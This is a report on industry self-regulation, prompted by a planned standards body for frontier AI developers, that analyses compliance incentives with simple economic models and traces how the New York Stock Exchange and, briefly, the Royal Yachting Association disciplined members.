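# Self-regulation by membership: what stock exchanges and sports bodies show about shared safety standards for AI developers

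## Why would a member obey a rule that only other members enforce?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three leading AI developers, plan to found a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) that would set safety standards "without government oversight", The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026. The companies modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that regulates US brokers. But according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), nobody has yet set out what enforcement powers SAFA would have. That is why the record of older bodies that policed their own members matters now.

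Self-regulation means that participants in an industry or activity write, monitor and enforce its rules through a shared body. If that body is private, it is called a self-regulatory organization, or SRO, whether or not a government supervises it. Stock exchanges, bar associations and sports federations are examples. In *Self-Regulation*, a survey of the law and economics of the subject, Ogus (1997) points out that the term is slightly misleading, because read literally it would cover any standard that a firm's managers set for their own staff. Lawyers use it for a constraint that a group places on its members to reach results they would not reach if each simply followed the market. Some writers use the term more broadly. Hutter (2006), in *The Role of Non-State Actors in Regulation*, includes a single firm that sets and enforces its own standards. The narrower sense is more useful here,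 because a firm that breaks its own policy answers only to itself.

An SRO has to write rules, detect breaches and punish them. Hutter, borrowing from the political scientist Christopher Hood and colleagues, calls these jobs standard setting, information gathering and behavior modification. The last term is broader than punishment because it includes persuasion as well as deterrence. The second and third jobs are much harder than the first. Writing a rule takes a committee and some patience, but detecting breaches requires members to open their records to possible competitors, and punishing them requires members to harm one of their own.

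Defenders of self-regulation argue mainly that it costs less. Ogus lists their reasons: practitioners know the trade better than officials do, so they write and interpret standards more cheaply; people who trust each other are cheaper to monitor; informal rules are quicker to amend; and the industry pays, not the taxpayer. Critics reply that a body which writes the rules, judges the accused and sets the penalty answers to no one outside it. Economists add that such bodies tend to use their powers to keep out competitors and raise prices. Ogus quotes the economist John Kay's remark that with self-regulation "regulatory capture is there from the outset", where capture means that a regulator serves the industry it oversees.

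### From private club to supervised regulator

SROs differ widely in how much help they get from public authorities. Ogus arranges them on two scales, autonomy from government and legal force. At one end of the autonomy scale, a group makes rules purely for itself. At the other, a minister or public authority must approve the rules. In between, representatives of the public take part in decisions without controlling them. On the scale of legal force, some rules are formally binding and carry legal sanctions if broken. Some are codes that apply unless the accused can show that it met the same goal in another way. Others rest on sanctions outside the law, such as ostracism, and others are wholly voluntary. Three positions on these scales matter most in explaining why members obey.

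| Type of body | Who approves the rules | Heaviest penalty | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely private club | The members | Expulsion, with the loss of whatever the club provides | Carry on the same activity without joining |
| Club whose contracts courts enforce | The members, within the limits of contract law | Expulsion, plus fines and debts that a court will order a member to pay | Carry on the same activity without joining |
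| Supervised SRO with compulsory membership | The SRO, subject to a government agency | Expulsion that ends the right to do business, plus fines | Nothing lawful, short of joining |

A purely private club can threaten its members only with losing the benefits of membership. That threat has sometimes been enough. Ogus cites studies of diamond traders and of the Maghribi merchants of the medieval Mediterranean, and reports that informal control generally works where the group is small enough for members to keep meeting face to face and power is not concentrated among a few of them.

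Courts make a club's rules considerably easier to enforce, even if no statute mentions the club. When joining means signing a contract, a court can make a member pay a fine or comply with an arbitrator's decision long after that member has stopped caring what the others think.

FINRA is at the far end of the range. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets, approves FINRA's rules, reviews its penalties and can step in itself. A firm that wants to deal in securities with the US public generally has to belong to FINRA. This is supervised self-regulation. State backing is the help such a body gets from public power, whether through courts, laws that make membership necessary, or an agency that acts when the body does not. SAFA's founders have copied the design of a body with a great deal of state backing, but under current plans SAFA would start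 with little or none.

### The sum a member does

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to follow a rule, and compliance would cost it C. Let p be the chance that the body both catches a breach and punishes it. Let V be the membership value, meaning what the firm would lose over time by leaving or being expelled, and let F be any fine the body can collect in addition.

A firm that complies pays C and keeps its membership, so it ends with V − C. A firm that breaks the rule saves C. With probability 1 − p nothing happens and it keeps V; with probability p it loses V and pays F as well. On average that leaves it with V − p × (V + F). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

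C ≤ p × (V + F).

An example with invented numbers illustrates the condition. Suppose a trade association requires each member to pay for a yearly outside inspection that costs $2 million. Membership is worth $15 million to a firm, and a firm that skips the inspection has a one-in-five chance of losing its membership and paying a $5 million fine. The expected loss from cheating is 0.2 × (15 + 5), or $4 million. That is more than the $2 million cost, so the firm pays for the inspection. The table changes one or two terms at a time (money in millions of dollars).

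| Case | C | p | V | F | p × (V + F) | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.2 | 15 | 5 | 4 | Complies |
| The inspection costs more | 5 | 0.2 | 15 | 5 | 4 | Cheats |
| Detection gets worse | 2 | 0.05 | 15 | 5 | 1 | Cheats |
| Membership loses value | 2 | 0.2 | 3 | 5 | 1.6 | Cheats |
| No fine | 2 | 0.2 | 15 | 0 | 3 | Complies |
| Poor detection, much larger fine | 2 | 0.05 | 15 | 25 | 2 | Just complies |

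The chance of punishment, p, matters most because it multiplies everything else. An association that punishes one cheat in twenty needs a fine five times as large as one that punishes one in five, just to make a firm indifferent between complying and cheating. That chance depends on both detection and enforcement. If inspectors find half of all breaches and the membership committee acts on two findings in five, p is 0.5 × 0.4, or the starting value of 0.2. Failing to act on a breach therefore weakens deterrence as much as failing to detect it.

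A private club often cannot collect a fine. A member free to leave will pay only if staying is worth more than the fine, so the club can never extract more than V. Nor can it collect a fine from a firm it also expels. F adds to V only where a court will order payment or the club already holds some of the member's property. A broker's seat on the New York Stock Exchange worked as a bond of this kind.

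V is what membership brings in later years minus what compliance will cost in those years. A rule that becomes permanently more expensive therefore weakens obedience in two ways, by raising C now and by lowering V.

Instead of breaking the rule in secret, the firm can resign. Resignation is public, so detection no longer matters. The firm saves C, loses V for certain and, if it leaves before anyone has charged it, pays no fine. It stays only if C is no larger than V. The firm in the table whose membership is worth $3 million will cheat but not leave, because leaving would cost it $3 million to save $2 million. If its membership were worth $1 million, it would leave. Better inspectors and heavier fines do nothing to keep such a firm from leaving, and may even drive it out by removing the more profitable option of staying and cheating. Any body whose members lose little by leaving faces this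 limit.

### The same sum over many years

Game theorists show where V comes from by building it up year by year with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this model, two parties repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, but each does best by cheating while the other cooperates.

Suppose two firms share a rule. In a year when both keep it, each earns R. If both break it, each earns a smaller amount, P (unrelated to the small p above). If only one breaks it, that firm earns T, the largest payoff. Each firm keeps the rule until the other breaks it, and from then on breaks it too. Let w, the weight on the future, be the value today of a dollar due next year, a number between 0 and 1.

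A firm that keeps the rule forever earns R every year, which is worth R/(1 − w) today. A firm that breaks it now earns T this year and P in every later year, worth T + wP/(1 − w). Setting the first sum at least equal to the second and rearranging gives

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With R = 3, P = 1 and T = 5, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If the gain from cheating rises to T = 9, the threshold becomes 6/8, or 0.75. The larger the one-time gain, the closer the threshold moves to 1, so any firm, however patient, will cheat if the gain is large enough.

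The weight on the future, w, combines a firm's patience with the chance that the body will still exist next year. A firm that values next year's money at 90 percent of this year's, and sees an 80 percent chance that the body survives, has a w of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. That is enough to keep the firm honest when T is 5 but not when T is 9. New bodies are at a disadvantage because their members have less reason to expect them to last.

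The threshold is another form of the compliance condition. Detection is certain, so p = 1, and F = 0. C is the gain from cheating for one year (T − R), and V is the loss of R − P in every later year. When T = 5 and w = 0.5, C and V both equal 2, so the firm is indifferent between complying and cheating.

In this version the only punishment is that the other firm stops cooperating. Expulsion can be harsher, because it shuts the offender out of things that members enjoy even when everyone misbehaves. If an expelled firm earned −3 a year instead of the 1 it would earn under general cheating, the threshold at T = 9 would fall from 0.75 to 6/12, or 0.5, and the firm with a weight of 0.72 would now comply. Expulsion also has an advantage in groups of more than two, because it punishes only the cheat, whereas a general return to cheating punishes the honest members as well.

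Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989), in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, found that the power to expel also solves a well-known problem with games that have a known last round. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, because no punishment can follow it. Everyone foresees this, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. In their model, each round begins with a chance to expel, a single vote is enough, and an outcast may return after sitting out one round. Cooperation can last until the final round if players lose more from exclusion than they gain by cheating and do not discount the future much. Everyone will cheat in the final round anyway, so the group loses nothing by expelling a known offender before it. The threat of expulsion is therefore believable, and it deters cheating in earlier rounds.

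*Cooperation Under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2004) describes a laboratory experiment in which group members received money that they could keep or contribute to a common fund, and could vote to expel one another. Contributions rose to nearly 100 percent of what people had, well above the level in groups without the vote, and the groups expelled only their lowest contributors. Contributions fell sharply in the last period, when expulsion was no longer possible, which suggests that much of the earlier generosity came from the threat. The experiment is little guide to secret breaches, though, because members could evidently tell who had given least. The chance of detection was therefore close to 1, and few industries are so transparent.

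### Punishing a member has a price for the rest

Both versions of the condition assume that the other members will carry out the punishment. Often they would rather not, and the economics of clubs explains why. The economist Buchanan developed the theory in a 1965 article to cover goods that fall between purely private ones, which one person or family consumes alone, and purely public ones, which everyone can share at once. A group shares a club good and can keep others out.

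James Buchanan's best-known example is a swimming pool. *Essential James Buchanan* (Essential Scholars, 2023) explains that the members split the cost of building and maintaining the pool, so each additional member lowers the bill for the rest. A pool of a given size has a best number of members, beyond which crowding outweighs the saving.

How much a club loses by expelling a member depends on how its current size compares with its best size. Suppose a club's pool costs $12,000 a year. With 40 members, each pays $300, and expelling one raises the others' share to about $308. With three members, each pays $4,000, and expelling one raises the others' share to $6,000. A crowded club may be glad to lose a member, but a tiny one can hardly do without one, which is a problem for any body founded by just three companies. A standards body that expels one of its largest members also loses much of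 its claim to speak for the industry.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen illustrate the problem with a parable. A tribe hunts together, and the more hunters there are, the more meat each one gets. One man stays home, and when the others confront him, he argues that they should forgive him because expelling him would leave everyone with less meat. They expel him at once. His argument fails because, in their model, members also punish anyone who does not vote to expel a cheat, anyone who fails to punish that person, and so on. A member who votes for leniency would therefore bear the whole penalty for it but get only a small share of the benefit.

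The argument is neat, but its conditions are hard for a real organization to meet. Every member must see every breach and every vote, and must expect all the others to follow the rule of punishing lenient members. In the model, a single vote also settles the matter. An accused member has many more chances to find support in a body that requires a majority, or a committee finding followed by an appeal.

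In *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2009) compares communities that share a forest, fishery, pasture or irrigation system, some of which had kept their rules going for centuries, to find what the long-lasting ones had in common. One of her eight principles is graduated sanctions, meaning that penalties start small and increase depending on the seriousness and context of the offense.

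Ostrom was puzzled that the first penalty in many of these communities was too low to deter anyone who weighed it against the gain from breaking the rule. The economics of crime, like the compliance condition above, implies that a penalty should outweigh that gain after allowing for the chance of not being caught. She concluded that a first penalty mostly provides information. It shows the offender that others have noticed, which raises the offender's estimate of p, the chance of being caught, and it shows everyone else that monitoring works. A low first penalty also leaves room for honest mistakes. She found that many people will follow a burdensome rule as long as they believe that most others are following it, and a small, visible penalty protects that belief, whereas ignoring the offense does not.

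A group is also more willing to impose small penalties. A club whose only penalty is expulsion will hesitate to use it for minor breaches, and members will learn that these breaches go unpunished.

In the surviving communities Ostrom describes, the monitors are either users or people who answer to the users. Some groups rotate the duty and others pay for it out of a common fund. She cites a study of 130 forests in a dozen countries, which found that local people with a recognized right to harvest were more likely to monitor what others took, and that the forests were in better condition where they did.

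It is unclear how far this applies beyond forests and fisheries. Ostrom reports a review by Michael Cox of 33 papers that tested her principles against other cases. Of these, 24, or 73 percent, supported the principles moderately or strongly, and only one strongly rejected them. All 33 concern shared natural resources. The papers did examine which principles mattered in each case, but the 73 percent covers the principles as a set, so it doesn't show how well graduated sanctions in particular were supported. Companies may also be more calculating than villagers. Ostrom notes that people in one-time experiments with a common fund typically contribute 40 to 60 percent of the best possible amount, although standard theory predicts they will contribute nothing. A firm's board, with shareholders to satisfy, may be less generous.

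### Outsiders who can undercut the members

A club's rules do not apply to firms that never joined. If an outsider can sell the same product without paying to comply, it can charge less, and members lose customers for following the rules. Competition from outsiders therefore lowers V. Membership in the trade association, which was worth $15 million, may be worth only $3 million once customers learn that non-members are cheaper and no worse, and a member that used to comply then starts to cheat.

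Ostrom's first principle, clear boundaries, deals with the same danger. When strangers can take from a fishery, a member who limits their own catch is, in her word, a "sucker". She also cites two other researchers, Morrow and Hull, who had seen development projects draw boundaries on paper that the users had no means of defending. They proposed amending the principle to require that users can effectively keep outsiders away. An industry body's membership list can have the same weakness, because it is a boundary that doesn't keep anyone out of the market.

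There are two broad ways to protect the value of membership. Members can control something that firms in the business need, such as a trading floor or a competition, and refuse it to outsiders, or the law can make membership compulsory. Both work by making it worse to be outside, which defenders of self-regulation rely on and critics object to. Ogus reviews studies of professions whose own bodies control entry through licenses. He finds strong evidence that lawyers, dentists and opticians earned more than competition would have allowed, and less clear evidence for architects and most other medical professions. Customers pay for those extra earnings, but the earnings also make membership more valuable, so practitioners who receive them have more to lose by expulsion.

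Ogus considers remedying the overcharging by making several SROs compete for members and customers, so that none can exploit a monopoly. He argues that if customers can compare standards, each body will have to offer the combination of price and quality they want. But a firm loses little by being expelled from one body if it can join another the next day. Competition between SROs that drives down the excess profits will therefore usually drive down V too, unless the bodies agree to refuse firms that others have expelled.

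### Rules that protect members and rules that protect strangers

The compliance condition is the same for every rule, but the chance of punishment depends heavily on whom a rule protects. If a rule requires members to pay their debts to each other on time, the victim of a breach is another member. Both parts of p are then high, because the victim notices the breach, complains and has strong reason to press for a penalty, and the other members can see that they might be next.

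When a member breaks a rule against misleading the public, the victim is an outsider who has no vote and may not know about the harm. The other members lose nothing if the breach goes unpunished, and some of them may be doing the same thing.

Suppose that a rule in the repeated game costs each firm 2 a year and benefits only outsiders. A firm that follows it earns 3 and a firm that ignores it earns 5, whatever the other firms do, so R is 3, while T and P are both 5. General cheating, which served as the punishment in the earlier examples, now leaves every member better off than general obedience. The members have no shared interest in such a rule, so it cannot hold however much they value future earnings. Most of the people whom an AI safety standard would protect are outsiders.

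Strong enforcement doesn't mean that a club's rules are good. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen show that the threat of expulsion can make a group follow a rule that leaves all its members worse off. More often, the rules harm people outside the group. Ogus describes professional bodies that fixed fees and banned advertising in the name of ethics. Their members had good reason to enforce both rules, which protected them from competing with one another.

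Ogus describes how a rule that protects outsiders can still come to serve the members. Buyers who cannot judge quality before they buy tend to judge the whole trade by its worst firms. One firm's shoddy work then drives customers away from the others, which gives the SRO a motive to punish that firm. Ogus reports that the economists Gehrig and Jost predict such self-regulation will last where monitoring is cheap, there are few local markets, and customers move fairly easily between suppliers.

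Scholars most often cite the example of the US nuclear power industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry's executives created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry-funded body that develops standards, inspects plants and investigates accidents. The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's book about it, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the members' position well, since an accident at one plant would turn the public against them all. Hutter calls the institute a rare success but draws two qualifications from Rees. The institute took several years to win the plants' cooperation, through peer pressure and through praise and shaming within the industry. A state regulator in the background, which the institute could call on for support, was also vital.

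Fear of the state can also directly motivate members to obey. Ogus reports that self-regulators in advertising and on the commodity exchanges became aggressive only when they saw a threat that public agencies would intervene. Under such a threat, members who break the rules risk bringing a stricter law on everyone, including themselves. But members have to believe the threat, and Ogus doubts that they always will, because industries know that taking over their regulation is expensive for a government.

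## How did the New York Stock Exchange hold its brokers to its rules?

New York's stockbrokers began to police one another because the courts would not enforce some of their contracts. In April 1792, after Wall Street's first great crash, the state legislature passed a law against "stock-jobbing", or speculative dealing in securities. *The Institution of Experience*, the SEC Historical Society's history of self-regulation in the securities industry, explains that the law stopped courts from enforcing time contracts, in which a seller promises to deliver a security at a set price on a set later date. The law made such contracts "absolutely null, void, and of no effect" (quoted in Stringham 2016).

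A broker might agree in March to deliver 100 shares in May at $50 each. If the price had risen to $60 by May, he would lose $1,000 by buying the shares and delivering them as promised, and no court would make him do it. Few people would make such a deal with a stranger, but brokers wanted to make these deals regularly.

In May 1792, 24 brokers signed the Buttonwood Agreement, a pledge to deal with one another. The state had banned open-air auctions of securities, so trading moved indoors, into coffeehouses. In 1817 brokers formed a club with written rules, the New York Stock and Exchange Board, which became the New York Stock Exchange in 1863. *The Origin of the New York Stock Exchange, 1791-1860* (Banner 1998) attributes its early growth largely to the brokers' success in regulating themselves. A law meant to discourage speculation had made some of their contracts unenforceable. Banner argues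 that this made self-regulation more valuable, because in the early decades no other institution could settle disputes over so much of the market. The law thus gave speculators a reason to join the club and obey its rules.

### Admission, fines and suspension

The exchange began by choosing its members carefully. It had only 75 in 1848, fewer than the exchanges in Boston and Philadelphia, and the SEC Historical Society reports that the exchange closely monitored their solvency. Stringham's *The Past and Future of Exchanges as Regulators* (2016) reports that the initiation fee reached $400 by 1848 and $3,000 by 1865, and compares it to a bond, because a broker expelled for breaking the rules forfeited it.

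Most penalties were small. Under the 1817 rules, members paid a fine if they missed the calling of the stocks, the session at which the board traded each security in turn. By the 1860s a member paid $1 for standing on a table or chair and $5 for smoking in the boardroom, and he was suspended for a week for indecorous language. A member who refused to comply could have a hearing, and if he persisted, two-thirds of the board could expel him. Ostrom found the same gradual increase in penalties among long-lasting fisheries and irrigation systems.

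The board treated an unpaid debt to another member much more seriously. It promptly suspended defaulters, and because the victim was a fellow member, the chance of punishment, p, was close to 1. The broker facing a $1,000 loss in May would therefore deliver the shares if he expected to earn more than $1,000 from future trading with the other members.

### The seat as a bond

In the late 1860s the exchange began letting members sell their memberships, or seats, which made a seat an asset that a member could lose. Stringham dates the change to 1868. *A little seat exchange history* (Vanek-Smith, 2006) dates it to 1869, when the first seat sold for $4,000.

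In October 1883 Des Marets, a longtime member of the New York Stock Exchange, became insolvent, and the exchange suspended him. Its governing committee decided that he had failed through reckless and unbusinesslike dealing and barred him from returning. In December the exchange sold his seat for $25,000 and divided the money among the members he owed. Belton, to whom Des Marets had assigned his rights, sued for the $25,000. The New York Court of Appeals ruled for the exchange in *Belton v. Hatch* (1888). It reasoned that Des Marets had acquired property when he joined, but that the exchange had attached conditions to it, and he had signed the constitution that contained them.

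The court distinguished misconduct from bad luck. A member in good standing could propose a successor and keep whatever the successor paid. If a member died or became insolvent without acting dishonestly, the exchange could pay out what remained after settling claims against him. Only a member who forfeited his place through misconduct got nothing for it.

When the exchange sold a failed broker's seat, it paid his debts to other members before outside creditors received anything. The U.S. Supreme Court had already approved such a rule in *Hyde v. Woods* (1876). These rules made it safer for brokers to trade with one another, but they left customers with less to collect from a broker who failed.

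The seat also changed what a member stood to lose by breaking a rule. *The Highest Price Ever* (Davis, Neal and White, 2005) describes seats as capital assets whose prices reflect the profits that brokers expect from access to the exchange. A broker who resigned gave up those profits but could sell the seat. If he expected to earn about as much from it as the buyer did, leaving cost him almost nothing, so V was close to zero. If the exchange expelled him for misconduct, he lost the sale price too. That price was F, a fine that the exchange could collect without going to court because it controlled the seat.

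The exchange could let members resign this easily because a departing member had to transfer his seat to someone the admissions committee accepted, and the newcomer then had the same amount at stake. Saleable seats also helped with the last-round problem, since a broker about to retire had no future trading to lose but still had a seat to sell. And because the exchange could sell an expelled member's seat to someone else, expelling him didn't leave fewer members to share the costs.

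Seat prices rose to a peak of $625,000 in 1929, according to Davis and colleagues, and no later sale had matched that by 1971, when their data end. Early in 1929 the members voted to increase the number of seats from 1,100 to 1,375 and gave each existing member the right to a quarter of a new one. White reports that John D. Rockefeller sold his quarter for $125,000 on October 3, 1929, which valued a whole new seat at $500,000. After the crash, TIME reported a sale at $265,000 in 1930. The table uses real seat prices and invented chances of punishment to show what a broker could expect to lose by an offense that would cost him his seat.

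| Seat price | Punished one time in two | One time in ten | One time in a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 (1883) | $12,500 | $2,500 | $250 |
| $625,000 (1929 peak) | $312,500 | $62,500 | $6,250 |
| $265,000 (1930) | $132,500 | $26,500 | $2,650 |

At the 1929 price, even a one-in-ten chance of expulsion would have outweighed most of what a broker could gain by cheating a single customer. But the seat's price fell by almost half between October 1929 and the 1930 sale, so it was worth much less as a bond when brokers were most likely to fail and their creditors most needed the money. The seat also gave no protection against conduct that the exchange never punished.

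### Trial by committee

In 1869 a new constitution gave all legislative, judicial and administrative power to a governing committee of 42, so the members no longer judged one another as a body. An arbitration committee heard disputes over contracts, and a business conduct committee investigated manipulators. The governing committee could fine, suspend or expel a member for conduct "inconsistent with just and equitable principles of trade", a phrase broad enough to cover legal acts. According to the SEC Historical Society, the governing committee tended to be lenient unless an offense threatened the exchange itself.

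The exchange protected its power to discipline members by refusing to become a corporation. *The Work of the Stock Exchange*, by the exchange's economist, Meeker, explains that this discipline rested on a contract in which each member accepted the rules and the penalties. Under a charter, the legislature would have controlled the terms of membership. Critics repeatedly proposed incorporation, most prominently during the 1912 congressional inquiry into the "Money Trust", the supposed control of American finance by a few bankers. According to the SEC Historical Society, lawmakers decided that the exchange's ability to punish unethical as well as illegal conduct was too valuable to lose.

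Judges did insist on a fair hearing. In 1882 the governing committee expelled a broker, W. J. Hutchinson, for "obvious fraud" in handling the account of a customer named Duff. It also confiscated his seat, worth at least $30,000 according to the affidavits. Hutchinson had read out his defense and left the room before the committee questioned Duff again. In 1884 a judge of the New York Supreme Court, a trial court, found this unjust because Hutchinson had no chance to cross-examine Duff. Meeker reports that the courts ultimately upheld the expulsion but not the confiscation, and calls it the only case in which they had altered a committee decision to any important degree. He also recalls that seats were then worth only a few thousand dollars.

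For decades a broker could not sue over a time contract, but the courts would uphold the membership contract under which he had agreed that he could lose his seat. In this report's terms, the exchange was a club whose contracts courts enforced.

### Prices and listings

Members also had the exclusive right to trade on the floor, where they set prices that brokers elsewhere relied on. By the late 1850s, the SEC Historical Society reports, the telegraph carried the board's prices to traders in nearly every other major American city, which gave the board influence far beyond its size. The 1869 reorganization created a committee on quotations.

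The people who read those prices had to trust them without seeing who was trading. According to the U.S. Senate's 1934 report on stock exchange practices, members and their firms, trading for their own accounts, made up about 27 percent of the shares bought and sold on the exchange in July 1933. The ticker did not distinguish these trades from the public's, so a reader could easily mistake members' trading for a revival of public confidence.

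Companies were not members of the exchange, but it had some power over them because it controlled listing. By 1865 it kept a regular list and a secondary list, and a company had to submit a full statement of its capital and resources to get on the regular list. In 1899 the exchange began to require annual reports from listed companies, and in 1926 it barred companies with nonvoting stock. Stringham argues that without such rules fraudulent ventures would have crowded out honest ones, a problem that no investor could solve alone.

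The exchange had much less power over companies than over brokers. The law professor Mahoney (2003) notes in *Public and Private Rule Making in Securities Markets* that an exchange can fine a broker for a minor breach, suspend him for a worse one and expel him for fraud. Its main threat against a company is delisting, which is too harsh for small violations and may be too mild for large ones. Suspending trading hurts the company's investors and the exchange's own members at least as much as it hurts the company. Enforcement also took staff time, and in the months before the 1929 crash an eight-man committee had 759 listing applications to handle.

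### Rival exchanges

Membership lost value whenever customers could trade just as well elsewhere. The exchange's first big competitor, founded by brokers in 1863, called itself the Open Board of Stock Brokers to mock the older body's exclusivity. The two merged in 1869, which brought the exchange's most serious rivals under its rules. According to Davis and colleagues, the merged exchange had 1,060 members: 533 from the old exchange, 354 from the Open Board and 173 from a separate government bond department.

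The New York Stock Exchange did not absorb every competitor. The Consolidated Exchange, founded in 1885, traded many of the same securities and admitted members for a few hundred dollars without vetting them. It prospered until 1922, when its president was implicated in a series of brokerage failures. Customers moved to the New York Stock Exchange, and the Consolidated announced its closure in 1926. This is good evidence that investors cared how an exchange chose its members.

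In the late 1920s the New York Stock Exchange competed with the New York Curb market, which listed companies that did not meet the older exchange's standards, and with regional exchanges, where stocks also listed in New York made up more than a third of trading. Davis and colleagues calculated that the New York Stock Exchange's share of the total value of seats on American exchanges fell from an average of 89 percent in 1927 to 76 percent in 1929, even though its own seats were becoming more expensive. The exchange raised its minimum commission in 1924 but did not consider another increase, because it would have lost business to competitors.

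### The rules that members ignored

Fixed commissions were one of the exchange's oldest rules, and a member who charged less took business directly from the others. The SEC Historical Society describes the exchange's committees as severe with members who broke this rule. The committees did far less about fictitious sales, in which traders pretend to exchange shares to create a misleading price. Between 1817 and 1860 the board claimed to have detected two cases, and it punished nobody in either. Fictitious sales may have been rare, but the 1912 inquiry found that exchange officials had known of manipulations and done nothing, which suggests that detection was not the main difficulty.

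By the 1920s the common device was the stock pool. Several traders agreed, often in writing, to let one manager trade a stock for a set period, and they shared the profit or loss. In the reformers' account, the manager bought quietly, traded actively to push up the price and attract the public, and then sold. The Senate report counted 107 listed stocks that were traded in 1929 by pools managed by members or their firms. One pool traded the stock of the Radio Corporation of America. TIME's *Bear Hunt (Cont'd)* reported Senate testimony that the account of Meehan, the exchange specialist in the stock, was in his wife's name. A specialist was the member who handled other brokers' orders in a stock, so he knew more than anyone about who wanted to buy or sell it.

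Pools broke no exchange rule, as Richard Whitney, the exchange's president, confirmed to the Senate in 1933. He accepted that a pool could control a stock's price for as long as its shares and money held out. When asked what the exchange did to prevent this, he said he knew of no steps it took. His predecessor had also said he could do little. The SEC Historical Society largely agrees, noting that floor traders and specialists dominated the governing committee and regarded pools as a perk of the trade.

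The exchange could investigate quickly when it wanted to. During the 1929 panic, rumors spread of bear raids, in which traders sell heavily to drive prices down. According to Whitney's account, quoted by Meeker, the exchange told members early on November 13 to report their positions as of the previous day's close. President Hoover kept pressing the exchange about bear raids, and in his February 1932 *Statement on the New York Stock Exchange* he conceded that officials had restrained them "with a degree of success" before short selling increased again. Falling prices hurt most members' business while pools made some members rich, and the exchange acted more forcefully against bear raids than against pools.

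Jiang, Mahoney and Mei (2004) conclude in *Market Manipulation* that the pools mostly traded on better information and did not harm public investors. They compared 55 of the Senate's 107 stocks with other companies in the same industries. If the pools had pushed prices to artificial levels, the prices should have dropped back afterward. The stocks rose modestly when the pools formed and did not fall back in the short run. Over the following decade the stocks did worse than their industries, but only because of companies that had been selling new shares to their stockholders when the pool formed. The rest performed almost exactly like their industries.

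This weakens the reformers' claim that pools routinely cheated buyers. However, averages can hide a few successful manipulations, and the Senate never collected full records of the pools' trades. It does less to clear the exchange, because at least 12 of the 55 pools included an officer or director of the company concerned. If those pools profited because insiders knew that the stock was cheap, the people who sold to them lost what the insiders gained. No exchange rule protected these sellers, who were also members of the public.

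### Richard Whitney

Whitney fought federal regulation throughout the Senate hearings and told investigators that the exchange was "a perfect institution". He was already in financial trouble, and Traflet's *Lessons in Crisis Mismanagement from the 1929 Crash* traces his borrowing from colleagues back to 1930. He illegally pledged customers' securities as collateral for loans and took money from the exchange's Gratuity Fund. His distress selling should have triggered an investigation of his firm, but he sat on both the governing committee and the business conduct committee and escaped detection for eight years.

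A clerk eventually reported irregularities in the fund's accounts. In November 1937 Whitney's brother George, a partner at J. P. Morgan, had lent him $1,082,000 to replace the fund's securities, after borrowing the money from another Morgan partner. As TIME pointed out in 1938, two partners in the most powerful bank on Wall Street could therefore have warned the exchange months before it acted. Whitney offered to sell his seat if the exchange dropped the charges, which would have let him resign instead of being expelled and keep the money from the sale. Charles Gay, who had succeeded him as president, refused, and in March 1938 announced the charges from the rostrum on the trading floor. The exchange expelled Whitney, and a court sent him to Sing Sing prison.

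The threat of losing his seat had probably stopped deterring Whitney long before the 1938 scandal. A broker who owes more than he owns will lose his seat to creditors whether he steals or not, so he has little left to forfeit. Some other safeguard has to catch such brokers early, but Whitney helped to run the exchange's own safeguards. The exchange also had a federal supervisor, the SEC, which Congress had created in 1934. The SEC had been demanding a reorganization, and within months of the scandal the exchange had a paid president and three governors to represent the public.

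### Was the exchange a good regulator?

Stringham thinks the exchange's history shows that private rules worked without the state. Brokers traded for decades under contracts that no court would enforce, and by the First World War New York had overtaken London as the world's most important exchange. He argues that competition made exchanges look for rules that investors wanted. The record supports him on debts between members, and the Consolidated's collapse supports him on competition. His evidence that the exchange enforced its conduct rules strictly is weaker. It includes a 1922 statement by the exchange's own economist that punishment was immediate and thorough, which is hard to reconcile with how the exchange treated fictitious sales and pools.

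Mahoney argues from incentives rather than history. Exchanges earn more when people trade more, so they should adopt any rule that costs less than it is worth to investors. He concedes that an exchange owned by its members may fail to do this if it has market power, because brokers, specialists and floor traders will each want rules that give them a larger share of the profits. The New York Stock Exchange of the 1920s closely fits that description. Mahoney would solve this by exposing exchanges to competition and letting them become profit-making companies, but he would keep the SEC to investigate and punish wrongdoing, which he thinks government agencies do better.

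Pirrong (1995), in *The Self-Regulation of Commodity Exchanges*, gives a reason why higher trading volume may not be enough. He argues that members are likely to ignore the harm manipulation does to people who would trade anyway, since those customers keep paying commissions. The argument applies less directly to large stocks, because he is writing about commodity exchanges, where a trader can sometimes corner the supply of a good.

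New Deal reformers saw the exchange as a private club that served its members at the public's expense, and they had good evidence for this in the pools and in Whitney's committee seats. They had less reason to dismiss the exchange's rules altogether. It had required annual reports from companies more than thirty years before the federal securities laws, and Congress left it to discipline its own members under the 1934 Act.

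Banner takes a position between these two readings, concluding that self-regulation let the brokers both create wealth and capture it from people outside the board. Fixed commissions are the clearest example. After the 1924 increase, a customer who bought 100 shares at $80 paid at least $20 instead of $15. Some of that money went into the price of a seat, so customers were helping to pay for the bond that kept brokers honest with one another. Their contribution is hard to measure because seat prices also rose and fell with trading volume and share prices.

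## What can the Royal Yachting Association enforce, and what can it only recommend?

The New York Stock Exchange controlled one thing that every broker wanted. The Royal Yachting Association (RYA), the UK's national governing body for sailing and several other kinds of boating, controls different things that matter to different groups. Racing sailors need it to compete and sea schools need its name to sell courses, but someone who owns a small motorboat may not need it for anything.

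### Racing

Yacht owners founded the Royal Yachting Association (RYA) in 1875 as the Yacht Racing Association, which gave regattas a common set of rules. It took its present name in the early 1950s. World Sailing, the international federation, now writes the Racing Rules of Sailing, and the RYA adds some rules for Britain and hears appeals. Racing is voluntary, but anyone who enters an event under the rules agrees to obey them.

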